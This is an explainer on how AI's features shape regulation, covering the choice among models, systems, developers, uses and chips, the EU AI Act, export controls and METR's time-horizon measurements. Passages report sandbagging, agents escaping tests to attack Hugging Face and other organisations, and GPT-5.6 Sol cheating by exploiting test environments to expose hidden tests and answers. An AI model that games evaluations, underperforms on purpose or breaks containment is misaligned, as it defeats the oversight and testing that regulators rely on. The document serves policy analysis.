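# AI as a regulatory target: how its material features decide which rules can work

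## What makes a technology easy or hard to regulate

A technology is hard to regulate when officials cannot agree on what a rule covers or cannot see who breaks it, when too many people already own the technology, or when the countries that matter will not give it up. US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 bills on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer from the Institute for Law and AI. The bills cover subjects ranging from faked videos to biased decision software and AI systems that act outside human control. How well such laws can work depends on their drafting and on AI itself: what it consists of, how fast it changes, who holds it, what harm it does and who wants it limited.

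The regulatory target is the thing, actor or activity that lawmakers want a rule to change. The regulatory instrument is the legal tool they use to change it. With a speed limit, the target is how fast people drive and the instrument is a ban enforced by fines. A rule can fail if its instrument doesn't suit its target, even if everybody supports the rule.

### What each instrument needs

Seven instruments cover most of what governments have tried or considered for AI, and each works only on targets of a certain kind.

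- A ban forbids a product or activity outright. It works when officials can draw a line that keeps lawful things outside it, and when people can find a substitute or do without.
- A licence forbids an activity until an authority has approved it. It works when applicants are few enough to examine, when the danger is visible before the activity starts, and when the authority has the expertise to judge.
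- A disclosure duty obliges firms to report facts about what they do. It works when the firms know those facts and an outsider has some way of catching a false report.
- An audit sends an independent examiner to check a firm or product. It works when the examiner gets real access and has an agreed standard to check against.
- Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it. It works when the victim can trace the harm to a defendant whom a court can reach and who can pay.
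- An export control keeps goods or know-how from certain foreign buyers. It works when few suppliers exist, the item is hard to copy, and the buyers cannot soon make their own.
- A treaty binds states to a common limit. It works when each state prefers shared restraint to a free hand and can verify that the others keep their word.

Bans, licences and export controls apply before harm occurs, while liability applies mostly afterwards. Curl and Rozenshtein think the case for acting early is strongest when the harm cannot be undone or happens too fast for a court to respond, as with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. But early action requires officials to foresee the harm, and because AI has so many uses, their rules may well restrict harmless ones too. Under liability, victims bear the loss until they win compensation, and those who cannot afford a lawyer may never win it.

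### A working test

The same four conditions determine whether each of the seven instruments is workable. An authority must be able to define what the rule covers, observe it, stop or change it, and get enough actors to comply for long enough.

The scope of a rule is hard to define because lawmakers seldom write the rule about the harm itself. They name something more tangible that usually accompanies the harm, but either can occur without the other. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of definitions by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, gives several examples. The drafters of the Outer Space Treaty wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, but they prohibited placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. In the 1990s, US export rules classified a machine as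 a "high-performance computer" if it could perform at least 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so quickly that officials had to revise that threshold six times within a decade. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* points out that even a rule as plain as "no vehicles in the park" has this problem, because its author may never have thought of electric wheelchairs or drones.

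Maas cites Jonas Schuett's criteria for a good legal definition, which should be neither too wide nor too narrow, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. These criteria can conflict. A threshold of 195 million operations was precise but therefore inflexible. Tomic and Stimac (2025), writing on the European Union's AI Act, propose keeping the definition of AI systems from becoming outdated by basing it on components that stay the same while others change. This helps only if lawmakers can identify those components in advance.

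Compliance is also much easier to observe for some requirements than for others. An authority can easily check whether a developer submitted a model for review or whether a shipment of chips crossed a border. It is much harder to check whether a company's internal safety practices match its public promises. Curl and Rozenshtein note that enforcement in such cases relies on whistleblowers, audits and investigations, which cost more and catch fewer violations. An authority also needs legal power, staff who understand the subject, and a budget to stop or change what it observes.

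Whether firms comply with a rule depends on what they expect to happen to them. Curl and Rozenshtein cite criminological evidence that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, so funding detection may achieve more than raising fines. The structure of the industry also matters. A regulator can watch a handful of large firms closely, but where newcomers can enter cheaply, a rule that binds only the established firms may move the activity to less careful ones.

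Most AI rules target something narrower than AI as a whole, such as a crate of chips or a registered company, with clear boundaries that an official can identify. *Governing Hyperobjects*, an essay on the economics of AI regulation, argues that conventional regulation assumes its targets are observable, bounded and controllable, and that AI is far too large to fit. It recommends decentralised rules that communities make for themselves. This objection has force against rules that target AI as a whole, but less force against the narrower ones.

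### Leaded petrol, a favourable case

The removal of lead from American petrol shows how the test works on a target that suited regulation well. Refiners began adding lead compounds in the 1920s as a cheap way to stop engines from knocking (Newell and Rogers, *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, 2003). Half a century later the government had reason to remove the lead, because it ruined catalytic converters, the devices that clean exhaust gases, and harmed people's health, especially children's.

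The US Environmental Protection Agency could define exactly what its rules on leaded petrol covered. It defined unleaded petrol as fuel made without lead additives and containing no more than 0.05 gram of lead per gallon. It allowed this small amount because unleaded fuel picks up traces of lead from pipes and tanks that once held leaded fuel, as it explained in *Prohibition on Gasoline Containing Lead or Lead Additives for Highway Use* (1996). Lead itself caused the harm, so the agency could measure it directly instead of relying on a proxy.

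EPA could also observe the target. Lead stays in the fuel all the way to the pump, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) lists official test methods for detecting it. The producers could be counted, and Newell and Rogers put the number of refineries at 268 in 1973 and 324 in 1981. Every quarter, refineries had to report how much petrol they had made and how much lead they had used. The makers of lead additives had to report how much they had shipped to refineries, and EPA checked one set of figures against the other.

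Refiners could replace lead by spending more on other additives or different refining processes. Carmakers had to fit new cars with fuel inlets that accepted only unleaded nozzles, so that drivers could not easily fill up with leaded petrol.

Getting refineries to comply was the slow part. EPA scheduled its first limits on lead in petrol for 1975, then postponed them until 1979. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits, and small refiners pressed for relief. Large refiners that had already paid for new equipment came to see an advantage in keeping them. *Leading the Charge*, a study of the episode's politics, reports that the public firmly opposed deregulation. EPA resolved the dispute by letting refineries trade. A plant that used less lead than the limit allowed could sell the difference to one that used more. The limit on leaded petrol then fell from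 1.1 grams per gallon under the 1982 rules to 0.1 gram in 1986. Trading saved hundreds of millions of dollars, though Newell and Rogers judge that it probably also led to more violations and gave EPA unexpected monitoring work.

By 1988, total lead use in petrol had dropped below one per cent of its 1970 peak. The outright ban for road vehicles took effect only in January 1996, and by then all but one of the refiners that had made leaded petrol in 1995 had stopped. Aircraft, racing cars, boats and farm machinery remained exempt. The phase-out took more than twenty years even though the poison was measurable, the producers were known and a substitute was readily available.

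### From chips to users

An AI system involves many more parties than a gallon of petrol does. Curl and Rozenshtein group them into seven stages: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, the firms that deploy applications, the platforms that support or distribute them, and end users. One company can operate at several stages. Google, for example, rents out computing power, owns a large store of data in YouTube, trains models and sells products that run on them.

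Building an AI system starts with specialised chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Chip controls appeal to governments because only a few firms design these chips, fewer still manufacture them, and a single company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the finest circuits. Developers need thousands of the chips working together in a data centre with a very large supply of electricity. Some own their data centres, but many rent from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which already meter each customer's use for billing. Data, the other main ingredient, comes from the open web, crowd workers and specialist firms.

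Training uses chips and data to produce a model, which is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first phase, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment of a word. A program compares the prediction with the real continuation and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of these corrections, the model can continue almost any text sensibly, which requires a good deal of knowledge about the world. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts whole tasks, such as writing a proof or a piece of software. A person, another model or an automatic check scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

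Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For the pretraining of a standard model, in which every weight takes part in every prediction, engineers use a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of word fragments in the training data. The six arises because each prediction takes about two operations per weight and each correction about four. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion fragments therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer can calculate this before training begins, and some laws use this to set compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which legal duties start.

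Training produces a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, the file for the model in the example takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An ordinary computer can copy it, even though training may have occupied a data centre for weeks or months. Many developers therefore keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model. Others publish an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download and run. These developers cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them.

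Inference is running a trained model to get output or action from it. It takes roughly two operations per weight for each fragment of text. That is a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, though billions of requests add up. A user can let a model work longer on a hard problem, which uses more computation but often gets better results from the same weights. Companies build trained models into chatbots, hiring tools and agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). The most capable general-purpose models of their time are called frontier models.

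### Upstream and downstream

A government can intervene at any of these stages, but Curl and Rozenshtein argue that interventions become blunter the further upstream they are. The same chip can be used for climate research and weapons design, so a seller who withholds it blocks both. Deployers and platforms further downstream know more about what a system is doing, so a platform can, for example, prohibit the use of its tools for political advertisements without restricting other political speech.

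How much the bluntness matters depends on the harm. Sexual images of children are harmful in any context, but whether a fabricated speech by a politician is deception or satire depends on who shows it to whom. Curl and Rozenshtein concede that harms of the first sort are rare, since most capabilities have good and bad uses. They also acknowledge that precise rules require somebody to monitor individual uses, often a firm without the means or motive to do it properly, and that downstream rules fail against people no court can reach, such as foreign governments and anonymous criminals. Control over chips or data centres may be the only kind available against such people.

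Leaded petrol suggests that an upstream rule is blunt only to the degree that its target has many uses. The EPA limited lead at the refinery, well upstream of the exhaust pipe, but the limits were not especially blunt, because the additive had one purpose in road fuel and the ban could exempt aircraft and tractors by name. Chips are close to all-purpose, so upstream rules that target them are likely to be blunt.

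### The features that matter

Asking which features of a technology determine what rules can do is an established approach in AI governance research. Maas's 2023 literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, describes three types of "strategic parameters", features of the world that largely determine what kind of problem governing advanced AI is. Technical parameters concern what forms the technology may take, how quickly it may advance, and how it could cause harm. Deployment parameters concern who is likely to build and use it, and with what inputs. Governance parameters concern the conditions for intervening, including public attitudes and existing law. Maas traces many policy disagreements to disagreements over these parameters. For example, two people who fear the same harm may disagree about chip controls because only one of them expects progress to keep requiring vast computing power.

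In *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021), Maas also urges policymakers to look beyond the technology alone and ask how, when and why AI applications change social life. According to Rayón-Viña's 2026 review of Maas's 2025 book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, he argues that regulation fails when it focuses on the artifact. Policymakers therefore first need to decide whether a rule should attach to models, systems, developers, uses or chips.

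The technical features include what leading systems can do, how reliably anyone can measure it, and how well training compute indicates capability. They also include how fast AI changes compared with how fast lawmakers can revise a rule, which harms come with the present way of building AI, and whether a different method would bring different harms. The deployment features are how soon a capability spreads after one developer first achieves it, and where in the supply chain a government can change what many do by acting on a few. The governance features are political. They cover how readily states accept legal limits on a technology like AI (their regulation tolerance), and who at home supports or opposes such limits.

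## Whether a rule should target models, systems, developers, uses or chips

A legislature that wants to limit harm from AI can attach a rule to a trained model, the product that contains it, the company that trains it, what people do with it, or the chips that run it. The choice determines who has to comply and what an inspector must be able to see. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, thinks people who call for comprehensive AI regulation confuse the use of AI within a country with the development of ever more capable systems. Governments already regulate use, but he expects the usual methods to work less well for development.

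### The five objects

| Object | What it is | Who bears the duty | What the regulator must observe | How a party could fall outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One trained set of weights and the calculation that uses them | Whoever trains or releases it | How the developer trained it and what it can do in tests | Build a similar model that misses the definition, or alter an old one so slightly that it doesn't count as new |
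| System | One or more models plus the surrounding software, such as instructions, filters and tools | Whoever assembles and offers the product | The product as customers actually receive it | Change the filters or tools after the review |
| Developer | The company that trains models, with its affiliates | The company, for its conduct as a whole | Its spending or revenue, then its security, staff and internal decisions | Stay small, or divide the spending among several companies |
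| Use | An activity that somebody carries out with AI | The person or firm doing it, and sometimes the supplier | What people do with AI in each setting | Claim that the AI only advised, or act from abroad |
| Chips | The processors that do the training and inference | Makers, exporters and data-centre owners | Sales, shipments and locations | Smuggle chips, rent them abroad, or manage with unrestricted ones |

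Suppose a retailer uses a chatbot to rank job applicants. A rule on uses applies to the ranking. A rule on systems applies to the chatbot as the retailer bought it, including its instructions and filters. A rule on models applies to the underlying weights, which the developer probably finished training before anyone considered using them for recruitment. A rule on developers might cover how well that company protects its weights, without addressing hiring. A rule on chips applies only to the data centre and its suppliers.

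A law's trigger is the condition that brings someone under it, and it can concern a different object from the duty the law imposes. A compute threshold is a trigger based on a model, but the resulting duty may fall on the whole company. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that such a threshold fits well with rules on hardware, because chips supply the compute.

Even lawmakers who agree on regulating models have chosen different sets of models to regulate. A US executive order addressed "dual-use foundation models" and the EU's AI Act addresses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", while many laboratories prefer the term "frontier models". Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, warn that these terms are not synonyms.

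### Generality as an obstacle to definition

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-developed case against regulating models. Predictive AI does one job, such as estimating whether a borrower will repay. Generative AI learns patterns from a very large body of text or images without training for any particular job, and people then adapt it to their needs. Wang and colleagues argue that this generality and adaptability make generative AI a poor regulatory target.

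Wang and colleagues argue that predictive AI was manageable because most predictive systems help somebody decide about a loan, a job or a tenancy. These uses raise similar worries about fairness and accountability, so one set of rules can address them. A generative model can do the same jobs, but it can also write children's stories, draft contracts and debug software, each with its own dangers. A rule that covers all of these uses can rest only on technical properties of the model, such as its size and training compute, which are easy to measure but predict harm poorly. Wang and colleagues conclude that such rules end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", and that lawmakers should generally regulate applications and their consequences instead.

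The premise about predictive AI is only partly right. Lawmakers may agree that fairness matters but disagree on how to define it, and Curl and Rozenshtein report that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions, many of them incompatible. The decisions a rule should cover are also hard to define. In 2025, Texas legislators considered HB 1709, which covered any AI decision with a material effect on access to jobs or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a social media algorithm decides who sees a job advertisement. An employer who advertised a job on social media might therefore have had to write an impact assessment.

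One model can serve many purposes. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a model that found the cause of a rare crash in an investment firm's software and helped to map a third of Venus. Such different uses can still share a danger, because a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon has that ability whether the customer bought it to write contracts or stories.

Wang and colleagues accept technical triggers when rules on uses demonstrably cannot deal with the risk, when the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and when the benefits of the rule exceed its costs. They discuss engineered pandemics as a possible example. Their objection to regulating models, which is strong for unfair hiring, is therefore much weaker for weapons.

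The many uses of a model share a developer as well as technical properties. Wang and colleagues themselves observe that the firms at the top of the supply chain are few, keep control of core components and have immense market power. A regulator could start from those firms without first deciding what their models are for.

There is good evidence from outside AI that technical definitions invite evasion. European law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can yield crops with similar commercial traits. According to Wang and colleagues, these crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones. AI developers could similarly respond to a compute threshold by finding methods that need less compute.

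A shallow rule can still be useful if it gives other people facts they need. The retailer cannot judge whether its chatbot ranks applicants fairly without some information from the company that trained the model. Much of the AI Act's treatment of general-purpose models relies on this kind of disclosure.

### How the EU AI Act combines uses and models

One set of rules in the AI Act depends on how AI is used. It bans certain practices and places duties on "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use for recruitment. A separate set applies to general-purpose models whatever people do with them. A model counts as general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

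Every provider of such a model must prepare technical documentation, tell firms that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out these duties and the heavier ones for models with systemic risk, meaning those that could cause large-scale harm. Providers of these models must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

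The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, with a transition period for models already on sale. The European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures (the law firm Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

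Most of the rules on high-risk uses have yet to take effect. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments moved the main group to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The Commission originally proposed making the delay depend on whether technical standards and testing bodies were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Europe therefore began enforcing its duties on general-purpose models well before most of its duties on uses, even though Wang and colleagues regard uses as the better target. A regulator can start on models by writing to a few dozen companies, but to regulate uses it needs a workable standard for each setting.

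The Commission's AI Office issued legally binding requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two batches. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. If the information it gathers is insufficient, the office can evaluate the model. It also supervises AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise the other systems.

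The office has other ways of learning about violations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announces a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for firms that build on another company's model. Such firms may notice when a provider's documentation doesn't match the product. Staffing is a weaker point. Lawfare cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

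### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the main trigger for rules on frontier AI should be the company developing it, because they think no property of a model reliably marks it as dangerous. Training compute becomes a worse indicator as methods change. A law could name dangerous properties directly, such as a tendency to deceive, but experts still dispute what those properties are and how to measure them. Such a law would also reward developers for not looking for them. That last point is persuasive, though a company-based law only reduces the problem. A covered company stays covered whatever it finds, but it may still prefer not to discover something it would have to disclose.

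They also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy may steal a valuable training method, or an employee may sabotage internal safety systems. A developer may have one model that acts skilfully on its own but knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Neither is especially alarming until somebody connects them. These examples show why duties should extend beyond the model, but they don't prove that the trigger for those duties must as well. The AI Act uses a model as its trigger, yet it also obliges providers to secure their physical infrastructure.

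They would change the trigger itself, arguing that companies change more slowly than models. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on relevant AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Officials can track spending more easily than training techniques. The law must still define which research counts, and it does so by describing models that learn from broad data to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. This brings back the problem of defining general-purpose AI, but the problem matters less because so few companies spend a billion dollars on anything similar.

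A spending test may also outlast other ways of identifying which companies to regulate. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that while developers relied on ever larger pretraining runs, regulators could identify them by tracking compute and energy. If progress comes to depend less on such runs, regulators may be better able to identify developers from their financial accounts.

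The proposal has precedents in finance. American regulators examine banks largely as institutions but approve medicines one product at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan's explanation is that a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous, whereas a pill that has left the factory seldom becomes riskier because of anything its maker does. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers and keeps adjusting it resembles the bank. The comparison with a bank fails for open-weight models, which leave the company much as pills do.

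A company-based law avoids the practical problem of deciding what counts as a new model. Developers often build models by retraining or combining old ones, so a duty to report each new model would invite disputes about which models qualify. The law could instead require regular reports on any major capability or dangerous tendency the company has found, and an extra report before any decision likely to add substantial risk.

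A company might try to stay below the spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. But courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and there are so few firms at the frontier that this would be easy to spot. A harder objection is that, as methods improve, a company far below the threshold might offer a system that helps people make weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers will still pose risks, so rules for them will remain necessary. If only a few smaller firms built dangerous systems, a second company-based regime could cover them. If many did, Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer, and they recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient. Their reply defends company-based regulation as one part of a larger scheme, but the spending threshold would still leave out small firms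 with powerful models.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, combines a model-based trigger with a company-based one. It covers developers that train models above a compute threshold, but imposes its fullest duties only on those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A small firm with a strong model is therefore exempt from the most demanding requirements. For large developers, the choice between a model-based and a company-based law may matter less in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its latest models describes a single compliance framework for both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

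A rule can also target the right object but impose weak duties. ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal legislation, complains that no existing law requires a frontier developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. A proposal in Lawfare would go beyond disclosure by placing all frontier developers under a self-regulatory body whose rules have the force of law.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

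On 1 September 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products with identical weights. Anyone can buy Fable. When a user asks for code that exploits a software flaw or for help with advanced biological research, Fable passes the request to one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models. Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users, and at launch Anthropic offered it only to a set of US organisations.

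A rule on models treats Fable and Mythos as one object. That is right for judging what a malicious actor could do with the weights, and Anthropic ran its weapons tests on Mythos for much the same reason. But the rule cannot distinguish the product that diverts a request from the one that answers it. Nachez explains in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic applied the safeguards on the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, during inference, as a layer separate from the weights. The company could turn one product into the other without any training, so a duty triggered only by a new model would never apply to that change.

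A rule on systems would cover the difference between the two products, but an inspector would have to keep up with every adjustment, such as Fable 5.1 letting users search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 blocked. A rule on the company covers both products and also lets regulators examine how Anthropic decides whom to trust with Mythos. A rule on uses lets courts punish somebody who breaks into a computer with either product, if the police can find them. Chip controls cannot separate the two products because the same weights run on the same hardware.

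The US government tried to restrict the previous pair by name. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which also shared one underlying model, went on sale on 9 June 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to them, even inside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban included the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company would comply by switching both products off for everybody. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

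The order named two models, but whether access was lawful depended on the user's nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known US export control on a particular frontier model. The firm notes that many people reach such models through other companies' software, so checking who logs in to Anthropic's own site would not have been enough. Anthropic therefore suspended access for all customers, not just the foreigners the order restricted.

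The order also fitted its apparent purpose badly. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a way around Fable's safeguards, which is a fault in a system. The company claimed that other public models, which the order did not cover, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, and the government's letter gave no details to check the claim against. The controls ended on 30 June, according to an Anthropic message that Willison (2026) reproduced.

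### An open-weight model that somebody else retrains

Suppose a large developer publishes a model's weights and a small firm retrains the model on its own data. The firm can do this without knowing how the developer built the original.

Under the AI Act, an open licence does not release the original developer from its duties if the model poses systemic risk. The small firm's position depends on how much it changes the model. An unsigned web guide, *Who the Commission is actually chasing*, says the Commission's guidelines treat only those who significantly modify a model as its providers. But the size of a change may be a poor guide to its danger. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that retraining can change a model's behaviour markedly and unpredictably.

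Rules on systems and uses work better here, as long as the firm sells something. Article 25 of the Act makes a deployer who substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, legally responsible as its provider. If the firm turns the model into a recruitment tool, it takes on the duties for recruitment tools. Compensation is harder to arrange. Under American product liability, the supplier of a component generally pays only if the component itself was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it into the larger product. Wang and colleagues think courts will struggle to apply this test, because nobody can separate a retrained model into the original and the alteration.

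A $1 billion spending test would not cover the small firm. A rule on chips might not cover it either, because retraining usually takes far less computing than training from scratch. Regulators can still place duties on the original developer before it publishes the weights, while one identifiable company controls the only copies.

### A model that never leaves its developer

Companies can also use a model only internally, for example to write software or do research. No customer then receives a system that an inspector could examine. A rule on uses applies if the law already regulates the activity, such as trading on financial markets, but AI research has no comparable body of rules.

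Whether the AI Act covers models still being tested came into dispute after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Act applies to a model in testing only after precautions have failed. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, relaying Bloomberg in December 2026, describes a broader reading, under which the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during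 internal research. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

A rule on chips covers a model that its developer uses only internally, because the model needs a data centre whether or not it has customers. The data centre's records would show that the chips were heavily used, but not what the model was doing.

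A company-based law fits this case best because it can require reports on everything a developer is training, storing or running, but it still depends on what the company knows. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told reporters in November that the Commission had received incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic but still lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her explanation that AI companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

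## What leading systems can do and how well it can be measured

A company can report only what it knows about its models, and much of that knowledge comes from tests. A legislature could also impose duties on a developer once such tests show that its model can do something dangerous.

A capability is something, such as breaking into a computer network, that a model can do under favourable conditions. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and its score records how many the model completed on one occasion, with particular tools and a particular budget. The score may understate the capability if the tester gave the model too little time, or overstate it if the developer trained the model on similar tasks. How much harm the capability does also depends on who can use the model, the seller's safeguards, and how well likely victims defend themselves. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 is less useful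 to a criminal than Mythos 5.1, although their weights are the same.

### What a legal trigger needs from a test

Suppose a law required developers to guard a model's weights against theft once the model could break into a company's network unaided. To decide when the duty began, officials would need a test that was valid, meaning that models pass it if and only if they can attack real networks. The test would also have to be repeatable. If one laboratory passed a model and another failed it, the developer could pick the laboratory that suited it or challenge the result in court.

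The test would also have to be hard to game. Developers normally want high scores, which they advertise. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a company can use published descriptions of test tasks to buy or generate similar practice data. But if a high score triggered new legal duties, a developer would prefer a low one, which is much easier to arrange. The developer could give the model a small budget or clumsy tools. A model may also recognise a test and perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

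Officials would need a test before the first dangerous model appeared, because nobody can recall published weights. Some tests are too slow for this. For example, the only randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology used models from mid-2025.

### Time horizons and the sixteen-hour ceiling

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known measure of how much work a model can do by itself. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours, and it usually finishes them several times faster than people do.

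METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can check. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times. METR's staff look for runs in which the model cheated, and fit a curve to the results:

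P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

P is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time a person needs for it, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon (the value of t at which P is one half), and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. If β is 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of only 3 hours. METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

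The horizon also doesn't show how unevenly a model performs on tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model completes and some that it fails. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ended. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

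METR updated its time-horizon measure in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but they are slow to prepare, since timing a person on a month's work takes a month.

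The estimates held up fairly well when METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, with the new estimates generally falling within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). Errors in the measured times that people take to complete the tasks also affect the estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with an estimated horizon of 24 hours could then have a true horizon of about 10 or 55 hours.

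### GPT-5.6 Sol under a 24-hour threshold

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not settle on a time horizon for it, because it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

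METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The table shows what each would have meant under a hypothetical law that imposes duties on any model with a 50 per cent horizon above 24 hours.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Exempt |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Covered |
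| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Covered |

Scoring cheating as failure, as METR normally does, would have left Sol exempt. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this method puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

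The right way to score cheating depends on what the law is for. A model that steals the answer to a programming task has not shown that it can do a programmer's job, but it may have shown some of the skills needed to break into a computer. Scoring cheating as failure also has a perverse effect, because a model that cheats more gets a shorter time horizon and is more likely to fall outside the law.

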